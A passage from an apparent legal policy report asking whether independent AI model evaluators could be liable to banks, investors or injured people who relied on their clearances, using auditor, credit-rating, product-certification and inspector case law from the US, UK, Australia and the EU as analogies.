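The investors' expert identified more than 40 faults in the audit and calculated that Osborne had really lost more than $3 million in 1982. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning the board about weak financial controls, but his superiors did not send the warning. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found Arthur Young liable for professional negligence and awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

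The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for a careless audit. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if they belong to the group the auditor meant to influence, and they must prove they justifiably relied on a false statement in the report. Anyone the auditor should have expected to rely on the report can sue for fraud.

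An auditor cannot escape a claim of negligent misrepresentation just by calling its conclusion an opinion. Lucas explained that California courts can treat an expert's formal opinion as a statement of fact when the reader reasonably relies on the expert's knowledge. The defense that protected Moody's against the Colorado school district may therefore be less useful to an evaluator that issues a clearance to a small group of intended users.

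Under the jury instruction that the court proposed, an auditor intends to influence a transaction if it knows "with substantial certainty" that a particular person or class will rely on its statement in that transaction, even if it has no wish to help the claimant. It is not enough that the auditor should have foreseen the reliance. An evaluator that publishes a clearance while the developer is selling shares, and knows that the underwriters are giving the report to buyers, would be much closer to liability than one that only knows investors read its website.

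The court gave three main reasons for its rule, and they don't all apply equally well to AI evaluators:

- **The auditor has a secondary role.** The client writes the accounts and decides who sees them, yet the auditor may be the only party left with money after a bankruptcy. AI developers also control the information and its distribution. But a large developer will often still be solvent, so the evaluator is less likely to face the whole claim alone.
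- **Lenders and investors can protect themselves.** They can commission their own audit or negotiate better terms. A bank can also test a model before using it, but it usually can't buy access to the developer's internal records or to a version without safeguards.
- **More liability might not improve audits.** The judges thought that auditors might instead raise their prices or avoid young industries in which many companies fail.

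Justice Joyce Kennard argued in dissent that companies buy audits largely to convince outsiders, and that auditors shouldn't profit from outsiders' trust while avoiding responsibility for it. Small investors cannot afford their own audits, and it would be wasteful for every lender to commission one. Her objection is even stronger for AI evaluation, where a developer could not easily give hundreds of customers the access that it gives METR.

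Credit raters have also lost the legal protection of a large, undefined readership when they rated a private product. In 2014 a California appeals court allowed CalPERS, the pension fund for the state's public employees, to pursue a negligent misrepresentation claim against S&P and Moody's over three investment vehicles with top ratings. The agencies had prepared those ratings for a select group of investors, not the general public. Both later settled. An evaluator could face a similar risk if a developer shows its confidential clearance to six possible investors.

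### Shareholders in England

Caparo, a British company, bought shares in the electronics maker Fidelity and then took it over. It alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as a member of the public or as a shareholder deciding to buy more.

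A claimant in this position has to show that the loss was foreseeable, that its relationship with the auditor was close enough, and that a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The relationship is close enough if the auditor knew that its statement would reach the claimant, or a class that included the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant would probably rely on it. The UK Supreme Court has since told judges to reason from earlier cases instead of treating these points as a checklist. In the example, the bank would probably lose, for much the same reasons as in California.

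### A rating agency pays investors it never met

Thirteen town and regional councils in Australia recovered money from the rating agency S&P, which they had never dealt with. In 2006 and 2007 they bought about A$16 million of notes called Rembrandt 2006-3, which S&P had given its highest rating, AAA. The bank ABN Amro had designed the notes as a bet on the cost of insuring companies' debts, with up to 15 times the investors' money at risk. The notes paid back less than a tenth of what the councils had invested.

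In the trial judgment, *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, Jagot (2012) traced how the rating went wrong. The notes could earn AAA only if they failed in fewer than 0.728 percent of simulations. ABN Amro knew roughly how S&P would run the simulations and pressed it to use favorable assumptions. It also told S&P that the market's average volatility, the size of its price swings, had been 15 percent, when it was about 28 percent. S&P could easily have calculated the true figure itself but did not.

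S&P also assumed that one market measure would stay low for one year. If it had assumed two years, the notes would have failed the test. By the time S&P rated the notes the councils bought, it had decided that 15 percent was too low. But it treated those notes as a copy of an earlier product and did no new modeling. An AI evaluator could make the same mistakes by accepting a developer's figures without checking them, or by applying an old result to a new version of a model.

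The appeal court upheld S&P's liability in 2014. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports that S&P accepted by then that its rating was flawed, but denied that it owed the councils a duty. The judges answered that S&P knew a mistake could hurt the buyers of these particular notes, even if it didn't know their names, and knew what they could lose. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) reports that S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so there could be no more than 80 initial investors. The court also found that the councils had no way to check the rating.

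S&P, ABN Amro and the councils' financial adviser each had to pay a third of the councils' losses. S&P was also liable under statutes against misleading conduct, which do not require a duty of care. By issuing the rating, S&P had represented that it had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care, and neither was true.

The bank in the example has a weaker case than the councils because the evaluator could not calculate the maximum number of readers or the maximum loss. The bank may also be able to test the model itself. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that investors who can assess a risk, or pay somebody to do so, will find a duty much harder to establish. Such investors can still succeed, since the councils' adviser was a financial firm and recovered its own losses on notes it had kept. Clarke and Edwards doubt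 that an English court would so readily accept that it was reasonable to rely only on a rating.

The table shows whether each claimant could probably establish a duty of care. The evaluator knew that the developer had ordered the report for a funding round, and the investor took part in that round. The insurer discussed the tests with the evaluator before agreeing to cover the model.

| Test | Bank that read the system card | Investor in the funding round | Insurer that spoke to the evaluator |
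|---|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | No | Only with some direct link | Yes, if the evaluator acknowledged its reliance |
| Intended users (section 552, *Bily*) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseeability (Wisconsin) | Yes, subject to public policy | Yes | Yes |
| *Caparo* (England) | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Bathurst* (Australia) | Doubtful | Yes, if it could not check the finding | Yes, if it could not check the finding |

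### Proving reliance

A claimant to whom the evaluator owed a duty still has to prove that it relied on the clearance. In *Bily*, a jury awarded damages to an investor who had never received or read the audit report, and an appeals court reversed the award. Lucas worried that other claimants could invent their reliance later, since there may be no record of who read a report and when. The bank would need something like a pre-purchase memo in which its staff cited the evaluator's clearance as a reason to approve the model.

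The reliance must also be reasonable, and the Californian and Australian judges took nearly opposite approaches to this requirement. Lucas wrote that investors who understand an audit report should also know its limits, while those who don't understand it have no reasonable basis for relying on it. In *Bathurst*, the judges treated the councils' inability to judge the notes as a reason to protect the councils. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the appeal judges' view that council officers "could never have asked the right questions".

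This disagreement matters for AI evaluators because of redaction. An Australian claimant could argue that it had no way to check the finding in METR's October assessment because parts of the assessment were redacted. In California, METR could answer that it had warned readers how much they had to depend on its judgment.

### When a statute requires publication

A legal duty to publish does not give every reader a claim. Companies legislation required the audit in *Caparo*, but the judges decided that its purpose was to help shareholders supervise the directors as a group, not to guide their personal investments. A court would also have to decide the purpose of any AI statute that requires publication. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part.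 The legislature was mainly concerned with disasters, so a bank whose payment system failed might be outside the group it meant to protect.

Under a separate rule in Section 552, people who have a public duty to provide information can be liable to anyone in the class that the duty exists to protect. The California law, however, places the duty to publish on the developer, not the evaluator. In *Bily*, the court also adopted the *Restatement*'s rule about intended users without necessarily endorsing the rest of the section. The bank's claim would be much stronger if a statute required the evaluator to publish its findings for the benefit of business customers.

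US securities law already goes further for investors. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the newly registered shares can sue an accountant or other professional who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of that statement or a report used in connection with it. Buyers generally don't have to prove negligence or reliance. The expert has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe its statement. Damages cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares.

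An AI evaluator would risk liability under section 11 if it consented to be named as an expert in a prospectus, though courts may first have to decide whether its profession gives its statements the authority that the section requires. The statement about the threshold in Anthropic's prospectus was the company's own, so it does not make METR liable under section 11. A mention of METR's work without METR's consent does not make it liable either.

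Legislators can also create a narrower right to sue. According to Clarke and Edwards, EU rules from 2013 let investors who reasonably relied on a rating sue the rating agency if it broke specified regulations intentionally or with gross negligence.

### Whether disclaimers work

An evaluator can state in its report that it accepts no responsibility to anyone except the developer. The *Bily* majority saw no need for such a disclaimer, because it held that auditors owe no duty to unknown readers. Kennard, dissenting, would have imposed a wider duty and let auditors limit it with a clear warning. She recognized that a warning makes an audit less valuable to the client, but thought auditors should have to choose between giving one and accepting liability.

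English judges have accepted clear disclaimers since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which a bank escaped liability for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". In *Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015), a lender's claim failed because the two audit reports began with a disclaimer. The judge found the disclaimer reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, partly because a large bank could be expected to read and understand it.

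S&P's disclaimers failed in *Bathurst*. The trial judge found that S&P had not adequately brought them to the investors' attention, according to Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012). The appeal judges also rejected this defense, and Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* notes that S&P anticipated in its own contract that third parties would receive the rating.

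A more prominent warning helped an Australian seed company. Farmers had bought sorghum seed contaminated with a weed and spent heavily to clear their fields. The bags had a large notice telling buyers to return them unopened if they did not accept the conditions, which excluded liability for negligence. The lower courts held that the notice prevented a duty of care from arising. Gageler, Gordon and colleagues (2024) dismissed the farmers' final appeal in *Mallonland Pty Ltd v Advanta Seeds Pty Ltd*.

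Unlike the seed company, an AI evaluator faces the risk that the bank will read only the developer's summary in the system card and miss the warning in the full report. The evaluator's contract should therefore require the developer to print the warning beside the clearance.

The warning also has to be consistent with what the evaluator tells the public elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish conclusions that investors, insurers and users can rely on. If an evaluator advertises its work as reliable for these groups but disclaims all reliance in small print, claimants can use the advertising as evidence that it expected them to rely on its findings. The evaluator would be safer stating which model version it tested, when and with what tools, and which decision the developer asked it to inform. Even a clear and prominent disclaimer will not protect an evaluator that lied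 about its tests.

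## People injured by products a private tester had approved

US courts have held that a private tester can owe a duty of care to people endangered by a product it approved, even if they have never heard of the tester. The bank in the last example, by contrast, had read about the evaluator's finding.

### Section 324A

The main statement of this duty is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another person, paid or unpaid, and should recognize that a third person's safety depends on it. An evaluator that tests a model for a developer could fit this description. If it works carelessly and a stranger suffers physical harm as a result, the stranger can recover by any of three routes:

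- **Increased risk.** The evaluator's carelessness made the harm more likely.
- **A duty taken over.** The evaluator had undertaken to perform a duty that the developer owed to the stranger.
- **Reliance.** The harm happened because the developer or the stranger relied on the evaluator's work.

Physical harm includes damage to property, but the bank couldn't use section 324A because it lost only money.

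Before a court considers the three routes, it has to decide what the tester undertook to do and for whose protection. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the California Supreme Court rejected claims against Dow Chemical by women with silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical had researched silicone toxicity for the implants' manufacturer, which it half owned, but it did most of that work in the 1950s, and surgeons did not use the first implants until 1962. Six of the seven judges held that Dow Chemical could not have recognized at the time of its research that these women's safety depended on it.

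Justice Mosk dissented. Dow Chemical's scientists had helped write a 1948 article listing several hazards of silicones, and by 1950 a researcher had reported implanting a silicone tube in a patient. An AI evaluator could use the majority's reasoning if it tested a general-purpose model that another company built into a surgical robot years later.

### An exploding fire extinguisher

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a co-worker's extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label carried the word "Inspected" and the name of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a nonprofit that tests products for fire and other hazards. Hempstead sued both the manufacturer and UL.

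In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a worker injured by a fire extinguisher sued Underwriters' Laboratories (UL). UL argued that it owed him nothing because they had no contract, and that it did not approve designs. A federal judge in Delaware rejected both arguments and refused to dismiss the claim before trial, although he found no earlier decision about a testing company's liability. UL had tested the extinguisher against its own safety standards and put it on a public list, and the judge thought it was "straining at words" to say that this did not amount to approving the design. The county's fire code also let officials treat a UL listing as evidence that an extinguisher was suitable, which helped the manufacturer sell it to Hempstead's employer.

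The judge assumed for his ruling that UL had been careless, so the case does not establish that it was. UL blamed the explosion on the manufacturer, saying it had done poor metalwork and had not followed the design. An AI evaluator could make a similar argument if the developer changed the model after the test.

The ruling relied on the first route in section 324A. The judge reasoned that a careless approval obviously created more risk than a careful one. Under that reasoning, the first route covers almost any careless safety test, since a careful test would have left people in less danger. Many US courts have since asked instead whether the public was worse off than if the defendant had never done the work. A tester that overlooks a defect does not make an extinguisher more likely to explode, but residents may well be worse off if the extinguisher is in their building because the tester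 approved it.

### A seal of approval on slippery shoes

In March 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, wore them home and slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor. She said she had chosen them because they carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, told readers it had satisfied itself that the products advertised there were "good ones", and it was paid for the advertising and the use of the seal. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

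In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed Hanberry to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had used its reputation to help sell the shoes, so it owed ordinary care to shoppers who relied on its seal. Hearst argued that calling products "good ones" was only an opinion, but the judges disagreed because it had presented itself as an independent expert. The seal promised a refund, but Hearst could not limit its liability for injuries to that amount. The court had only Hanberry's allegations before it and did not decide whether they were true.

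The judges refused to hold Hearst liable without proof of carelessness. The seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples of the shoes, and Hanberry's own pair might have had a manufacturing fault that no sample would reveal.

The court relied on section 311 of the *Restatement*, which covers false information given carelessly that leads to physical harm. Under this section, the injured person doesn't have to be the one who relied on the information. If a hospital connects a model to its equipment because of an evaluator's clearance, a patient injured by the model might be able to sue the evaluator without having seen the clearance.

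Later California courts have kept this rule narrow. The law firm Severson reports that a shopper could not use section 311 to challenge a false "humanely raised" label on chicken because nobody had suffered a physical injury. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the Court of Appeal refused to hold a magazine liable for a product it had advertised, and noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision of its kind. An evaluator's published clearance resembles Hearst's seal more than an ordinary advertisement because it implies that an independent expert has examined the model. The resemblance is weaker if the evaluator earns nothing from the model's sales.

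### Hazards outside the test

Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died in 1999 with a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued UL because it had certified such appliances as safe. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the California Court of Appeal ruled for UL. UL had tested the appliances for dangers such as fire, electric shock and sharp edges, but had never undertaken to test whether they could cause cancer. UL's website described its work as testing for "public safety", but this did not persuade the judges. UL had also told Congress in 1979 that it used disclaimers for hazards it could not assess, including toxicity.

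The *Dekens* judges compared this with a 1994 case about plastic plumbing pipe. A nonprofit had kept the pipe in its directory of approved products for eight months after tests showed that the manufacturer was not following the required standards. During that time, a builder installed the pipe in an apartment complex in Sacramento, where it deteriorated and caused extensive damage. An appeals court allowed the claim against the nonprofit to proceed because the nonprofit had undertaken both to inspect products and to remove substandard ones from its directory.

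An AI evaluator can therefore reduce its liability by stating which dangers it tested for. If it also promises to withdraw a clearance when new evidence appears, it has to do so promptly. Evaluators may need to think carefully before making that promise, because users often find abilities in a model that nobody found before its release.

### A cracked ship and a home-built aircraft

Two English decisions from the 1990s reached opposite results on whether inspectors could be liable. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship sailing from South America to Europe, developed cracks in its hull. The US Coast Guard persuaded the owners to call in Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a classification society, or private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition. NKK's surveyor first recommended permanent repairs in a dry dock. The owners objected because this meant unloading the cargo, and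 he agreed to temporary repairs instead. The ship sailed on March 2 and sank a week later, without loss of life.

The lost cargo was worth more than $6 million. Shipping law capped the shipowner's liability at about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords held by four to one that NKK owed them no duty, even assuming its surveyor had been careless and the loss was foreseeable.

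Lord Steyn wrote that a duty would not be fair, just and reasonable, because international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both bought insurance on that basis. Inspectors would probably pass the cost of new claims on to shipowners, who would then lose the benefit of their cap. He also gave weight to NKK's role as a nonprofit that worked for safety at sea. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought the connection between NKK and the cargo owners was very close, because the surveyor knew that the cargo was on board and faced the same danger as the ship.

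In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), a passenger was hurt in the crash of an aircraft that its owner had built from a kit. The propeller did not match the gearbox. An inspector had certified the aircraft as airworthy, and the Popular Flying Association had issued a certificate that it was fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association both owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought *Marc Rich* had no bearing on an ordinary claim for personal injury, and he would have extended the duty to people on the ground.

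The main difference between the cases was the type of harm. The passenger had suffered a bodily injury, whereas the cargo owners were businesses that had lost insurable property under a well-established system for sharing such losses. The inspectors' power does not explain the different results, because the aircraft could not legally fly without a certificate, and Lord Steyn accepted that NKK decided in practice whether a damaged ship could continue its voyage.

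An inspector's power over the product can still matter in a personal injury case. In 2006 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man in Bangladesh who had drunk well water containing arsenic. A British research body had tested water in the area for other substances, but not arsenic, and published a report. The research body had no control over the water supply, unlike the inspector in *Perrett*, who could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

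### A cleared model used in an attack

Suppose an evaluator carelessly stops a test too early and reports that a model's hacking ability is below the capability threshold. The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards its policy requires above that threshold, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's ventilators. A patient suffers brain damage and sues the evaluator.

The evaluator would probably argue first that the criminals were to blame. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses this defense for developers. US courts increasingly accept it only when the misuse was unforeseeable, although some have protected gun makers even from claims about foreseeable misuse. An evaluator hired to measure hacking ability would find it hard to argue that a hack was unforeseeable.

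The patient would then have to show that the evaluator undertook a service to protect the public. This should be fairly easy, since the threshold is meant to prevent attacks. If the criminals had used the model to make a poison instead, an evaluator that had tested only for hacking could rely on *Dekens*.

**Did the evaluator increase the risk?** Under the approach in *Hempstead*, it probably did. Courts that compare the careless test with no test would ask what the developer would have done without a clearance. If it would have released the same model with the same safeguards, an evaluator that only gave advice did not make the patient worse off. But if the developer dropped safeguards because of the clearance, the patient would have been safer with no test. The case against a licensed verifier is stronger when the law forbids release without its approval, because its mistake allowed the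 developer to release the model. A license alone would not have this effect if developers could release models without asking the verifier. In either case, the patient would also have to prove causation.

**Did the evaluator take over the developer's duty?** Developers owe the public reasonable care. Courts usually find that someone has taken over a duty only if they do the work instead of the person who owes it, not alongside them. OpenAI's description of outside tests as a supplement to its own would therefore help an adviser's defense. The patient would have a better argument if the developer had closed its own hacking team and left all the testing to the evaluator. Even a licensed verifier might not have taken over the duty if the statute leaves the developer fully responsible for safety.

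The patient did not rely on the clearance, but under section 324A it is enough that the developer did. Internal emails might prove this by showing that managers cancelled another round of tests when they received the clearance. An adviser could answer that the developer had already chosen the release date or had reached the same conclusion from its own tests. Reliance would be easier to prove against a licensed verifier whose approval the developer needed to release the model. If the hospital relied on the clearance, the patient could also try section 311.

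In England, the patient would cite *Perrett* because the injury was physical. A verifier that could legally block the release, as European notified bodies can for many medical devices, would resemble the aircraft inspector in that case. An evaluator that only advised would have a better defense because it had no control over the model. Either evaluator could also point out that English courts seldom hold people liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime.

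### Deterrence or withdrawal

As in the auditors' cases, supporters of a duty expect it to make testers more careful. They also argue that injured people need compensation when the manufacturer can't pay. In *Marc Rich*, the cargo owners said a duty would make life at sea safer. Lord Steyn feared the opposite, because classification societies might become more defensive or refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it. He also saw no way to limit the duty to damaged ships, and NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. He admitted that these concerns were far from decisive by themselves. Lord Lloyd called the argument about insurance costs guesswork because nobody had produced any evidence.

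Justice Mosk raised the same problem in *Artiglio*. He wrote that protecting researchers from liability might encourage good work but might also remove a deterrent against bad work, and that nobody seemed to have measured the costs and benefits.

UL was still certifying appliances more than 30 years after *Hempstead*, which is weak evidence against the fear that liability would drive evaluators out of the business. But UL already listed over 375,000 products in 1967 and could spread the cost of a claim among many manufacturers, which an AI evaluator with two or three clients cannot do. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could afford to pay, and a small evaluator could not pay much. For one with $5 million in assets and no insurance, a $5 billion judgment is no worse than a $50 million one, and the victims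 would recover little in either case.

Evaluators may also worry about how courts will judge their work. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), warns that jurors without technical training could have to decide whether the tests an AI developer chose ten years earlier were reasonable. An evaluator who was sued would face the same difficulty.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate these risks properly. But liability could give those experts a similar incentive. After *Dekens*, the easiest way for evaluators to protect themselves is to test for fewer dangers and say so clearly. Developers might welcome this, because a narrower test costs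 less and is less likely to delay a release.

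## Two certifiers sued after disasters: breast implants and the Brumadinho dam

Two separate German certification companies, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, have faced claims from thousands of people harmed by something they or a subsidiary had approved. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared a mining dam stable four months before it collapsed and killed 270 people. French courts have held TÜV Rheinland liable, while TÜV SÜD still faces proceedings in Brazil and Germany.

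### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. It could not sell them in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, and it hired TÜV Rheinland for this in the late 1990s. The EU's medical devices directive of 1993 gave the certifier three main tasks:

- **Audit the quality system.** TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, and visited the factory.
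- **Examine the design file.** This described the implant and named the medical-grade silicone gel that PIP said it used.
- **Return periodically.** TÜV Rheinland had to check that PIP still followed the approved system. It could also arrive unannounced and test products, but the directive did not say that it had to.

PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Its staff hid the material and the related paperwork before inspections. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation within weeks. A criminal court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. PIP had no money left to compensate the women, so many of them sued the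 certifier.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud became public. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that she claimed €40,000 for non-material damage, such as pain and distress. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not buying the approved gel. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, then asked the EU court what the directive required.

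The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. Once it has evidence that a device may not meet the legal requirements, however, it must take every step necessary to carry out its duties, which include suspending or withdrawing the certificate if the manufacturer no longer complies.

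The second question was whether patients could sue the certifier. According to Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the Court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of these devices, but left national courts to decide whether notified bodies are directly liable to those users. A certifier therefore can't argue that it works only for the manufacturer's benefit. But the directive itself did not give patients a right to damages, so their claims depend on national law, which must treat them no worse than similar domestic claims and must not make them practically impossible to win.

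### Different results in France and Germany

French courts had begun ruling on TÜV Rheinland before *Schmitt*. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that in November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to victims, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. The court ordered provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 1,600 women. In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision because it found that TÜV Rheinland had done what the directive required.

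The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the Aix ruling in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but only for part of the period in which it certified PIP. In a separate case in January 2017, the Toulon court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of about €60 million to some 20,000 women. Disputes over which women qualified for compensation, and for how much, continued after 2021, and the total TÜV Rheinland will have to pay is unconfirmed.

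Schmitt lost when her case returned to the Federal Court of Justice in June 2017. The judges dismissed it because the lower courts had found no evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In February 2020, however, the same court decided in another PIP case that the German rules implementing the directive protect patients, so a notified body that negligently breaks them can be liable. It sent that case back for a new hearing. There is no confirmed case of a German court ordering TÜV Rheinland to pay damages.

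Part of the difference comes from general tort law. A French claimant must prove fault, damage and causation, but not a separate duty of care. In Germany, a claimant who relies on the breach of a statute must show that the statute is meant to protect people like her, and before 2017 the German courts thought that the certification rules were not meant to. French and German law have been closer since 2020, and the evidence about warning signs matters more.

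TÜV Rheinland said throughout that it was a victim of the fraud. It made four main arguments:

- PIP had deliberately deceived it, and also deceived doctors, distributors and the French authorities.
- The directive told it to audit a system and a design file. National authorities, which had stronger powers, were responsible for checking products on the market.
- Nothing it saw gave it reason to suspect that the gel was not the approved one.
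- Further checks might have failed too, since PIP prepared for inspections and falsified documents.

*Schmitt* supports the second argument almost completely, but the argument is weaker for later claims because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples. The third argument is a question of fact, and French and German courts have reached different conclusions on it about the same company.

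### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses notified bodies, but only for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. If the AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do, the notified body for that product checks the AI too. A company that sells a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, needs a notified body unless it has fully applied recognized technical standards. Companies assess their own compliance for most other high-risk systems, including those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit.

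*Schmitt* interpreted a different law, so it does not bind a court applying the AI Act. It is still the obvious starting point, because the Act was also written to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and relies on the same method of auditing a quality system and a technical file. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but does not specify whether an injured person can sue them. A court would therefore probably conclude that notified bodies exist partly to protect the public and then apply national law.

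A notified body for biometric systems might find it harder to use TÜV Rheinland's defense. The AI Act requires a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests to carry out adequate tests itself. Suppose the test logs it reviews show that a face-recognition system performed badly on older people, while the technical file reports no such problem. *Schmitt* would require the body to follow up the discrepancy, and under the Act it would do so by running its own tests. If it issued the certificate without testing and police wrongly detained someone because of a false match, it could not argue that the law left testing to its discretion.

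None of this makes a notified body responsible for capability thresholds. If a notified body certified a medical device that contains a general-purpose model, it would assess whether the device is safe and accurate for its medical purpose, not whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Who evaluates general-purpose models in the EU

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and requires developers to evaluate the most capable ones. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet this requirement. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

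Signatories set their own risk tiers, test their models against them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test each model that may pose a systemic risk. A developer can skip this external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators, including through a public call, and could not appoint any. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

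An external evaluator under the Code has an advisory role. It does not need a government designation and does not issue a certificate. This makes a claim based on *Schmitt* harder, especially in Germany, where a voluntary code probably does not count as a statute that protects the public. An injured person could still sue under the ordinary German rule on negligent bodily injury, or in France by proving that the evaluator was at fault. The evaluator could again argue that the developer made the release decision.

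If the Commission appoints an evaluator as an independent expert, the evaluator's finding may contribute to a Commission decision to restrict a model. A developer that objected would normally challenge the Commission in the EU courts.

### Two EU directives on liability

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The proposal mainly targeted companies that provide or use AI systems. It created no new duty of care, so someone suing a certifier would still have had to show that national law imposed one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no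 prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive did become law. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but not pure economic loss, so a bank whose payments stopped could not use it.

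Under the directive, manufacturers can be liable, including makers of components, and in some situations so can importers, authorized representatives, warehousing and delivery companies, distributors and online platforms. The directive does not list certifiers, notified bodies or external evaluators. A company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer can be liable as one, but a certification mark would not normally make the certifier liable in this way.

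This leaves claims against certifiers to national law on fault. It may also reduce such claims, because a victim who can recover from a solvent manufacturer without proving carelessness has little reason to sue anyone else. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a certifier was also at fault, though it might later recover part of the money from the certifier. The new rules would have helped the PIP victims little, because they already had a strong claim against the manufacturer, which had no assets to pay it.

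### A safety factor of 1.09

The mining company Vale owned Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão mine, near the town of Brumadinho. The dam held back about 12 million cubic meters of tailings, the wet waste left after ore is extracted. Brazilian rules required Vale to submit regular declarations that the dam was stable, and it hired outside engineers, including TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, to provide them. The subsidiary had the relevant number in its own calculations.

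Engineers measure the stability of such a dam with a safety factor, which is a slope's available strength divided by the strength needed to stop it from sliding. At 1.0 the slope is on the point of failing. One danger at Brumadinho was liquefaction, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the conditions in which this could begin. An expert panel that Vale convened in 2017 had recommended at least 1.3. A slope with a factor of 1.3 can lose about 23 percent of its strength before it is on the point of failing, compared with about 8 percent for a slope at 1.09.

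In May 2018 one of the engineers, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3, in which case, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration and the mine would have to stop work. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign. The team eventually accepted 1.05 as a sufficient minimum, citing published research, and signed declarations in June and September. They allegedly adopted new and faulty methods of calculation when they should have refused, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

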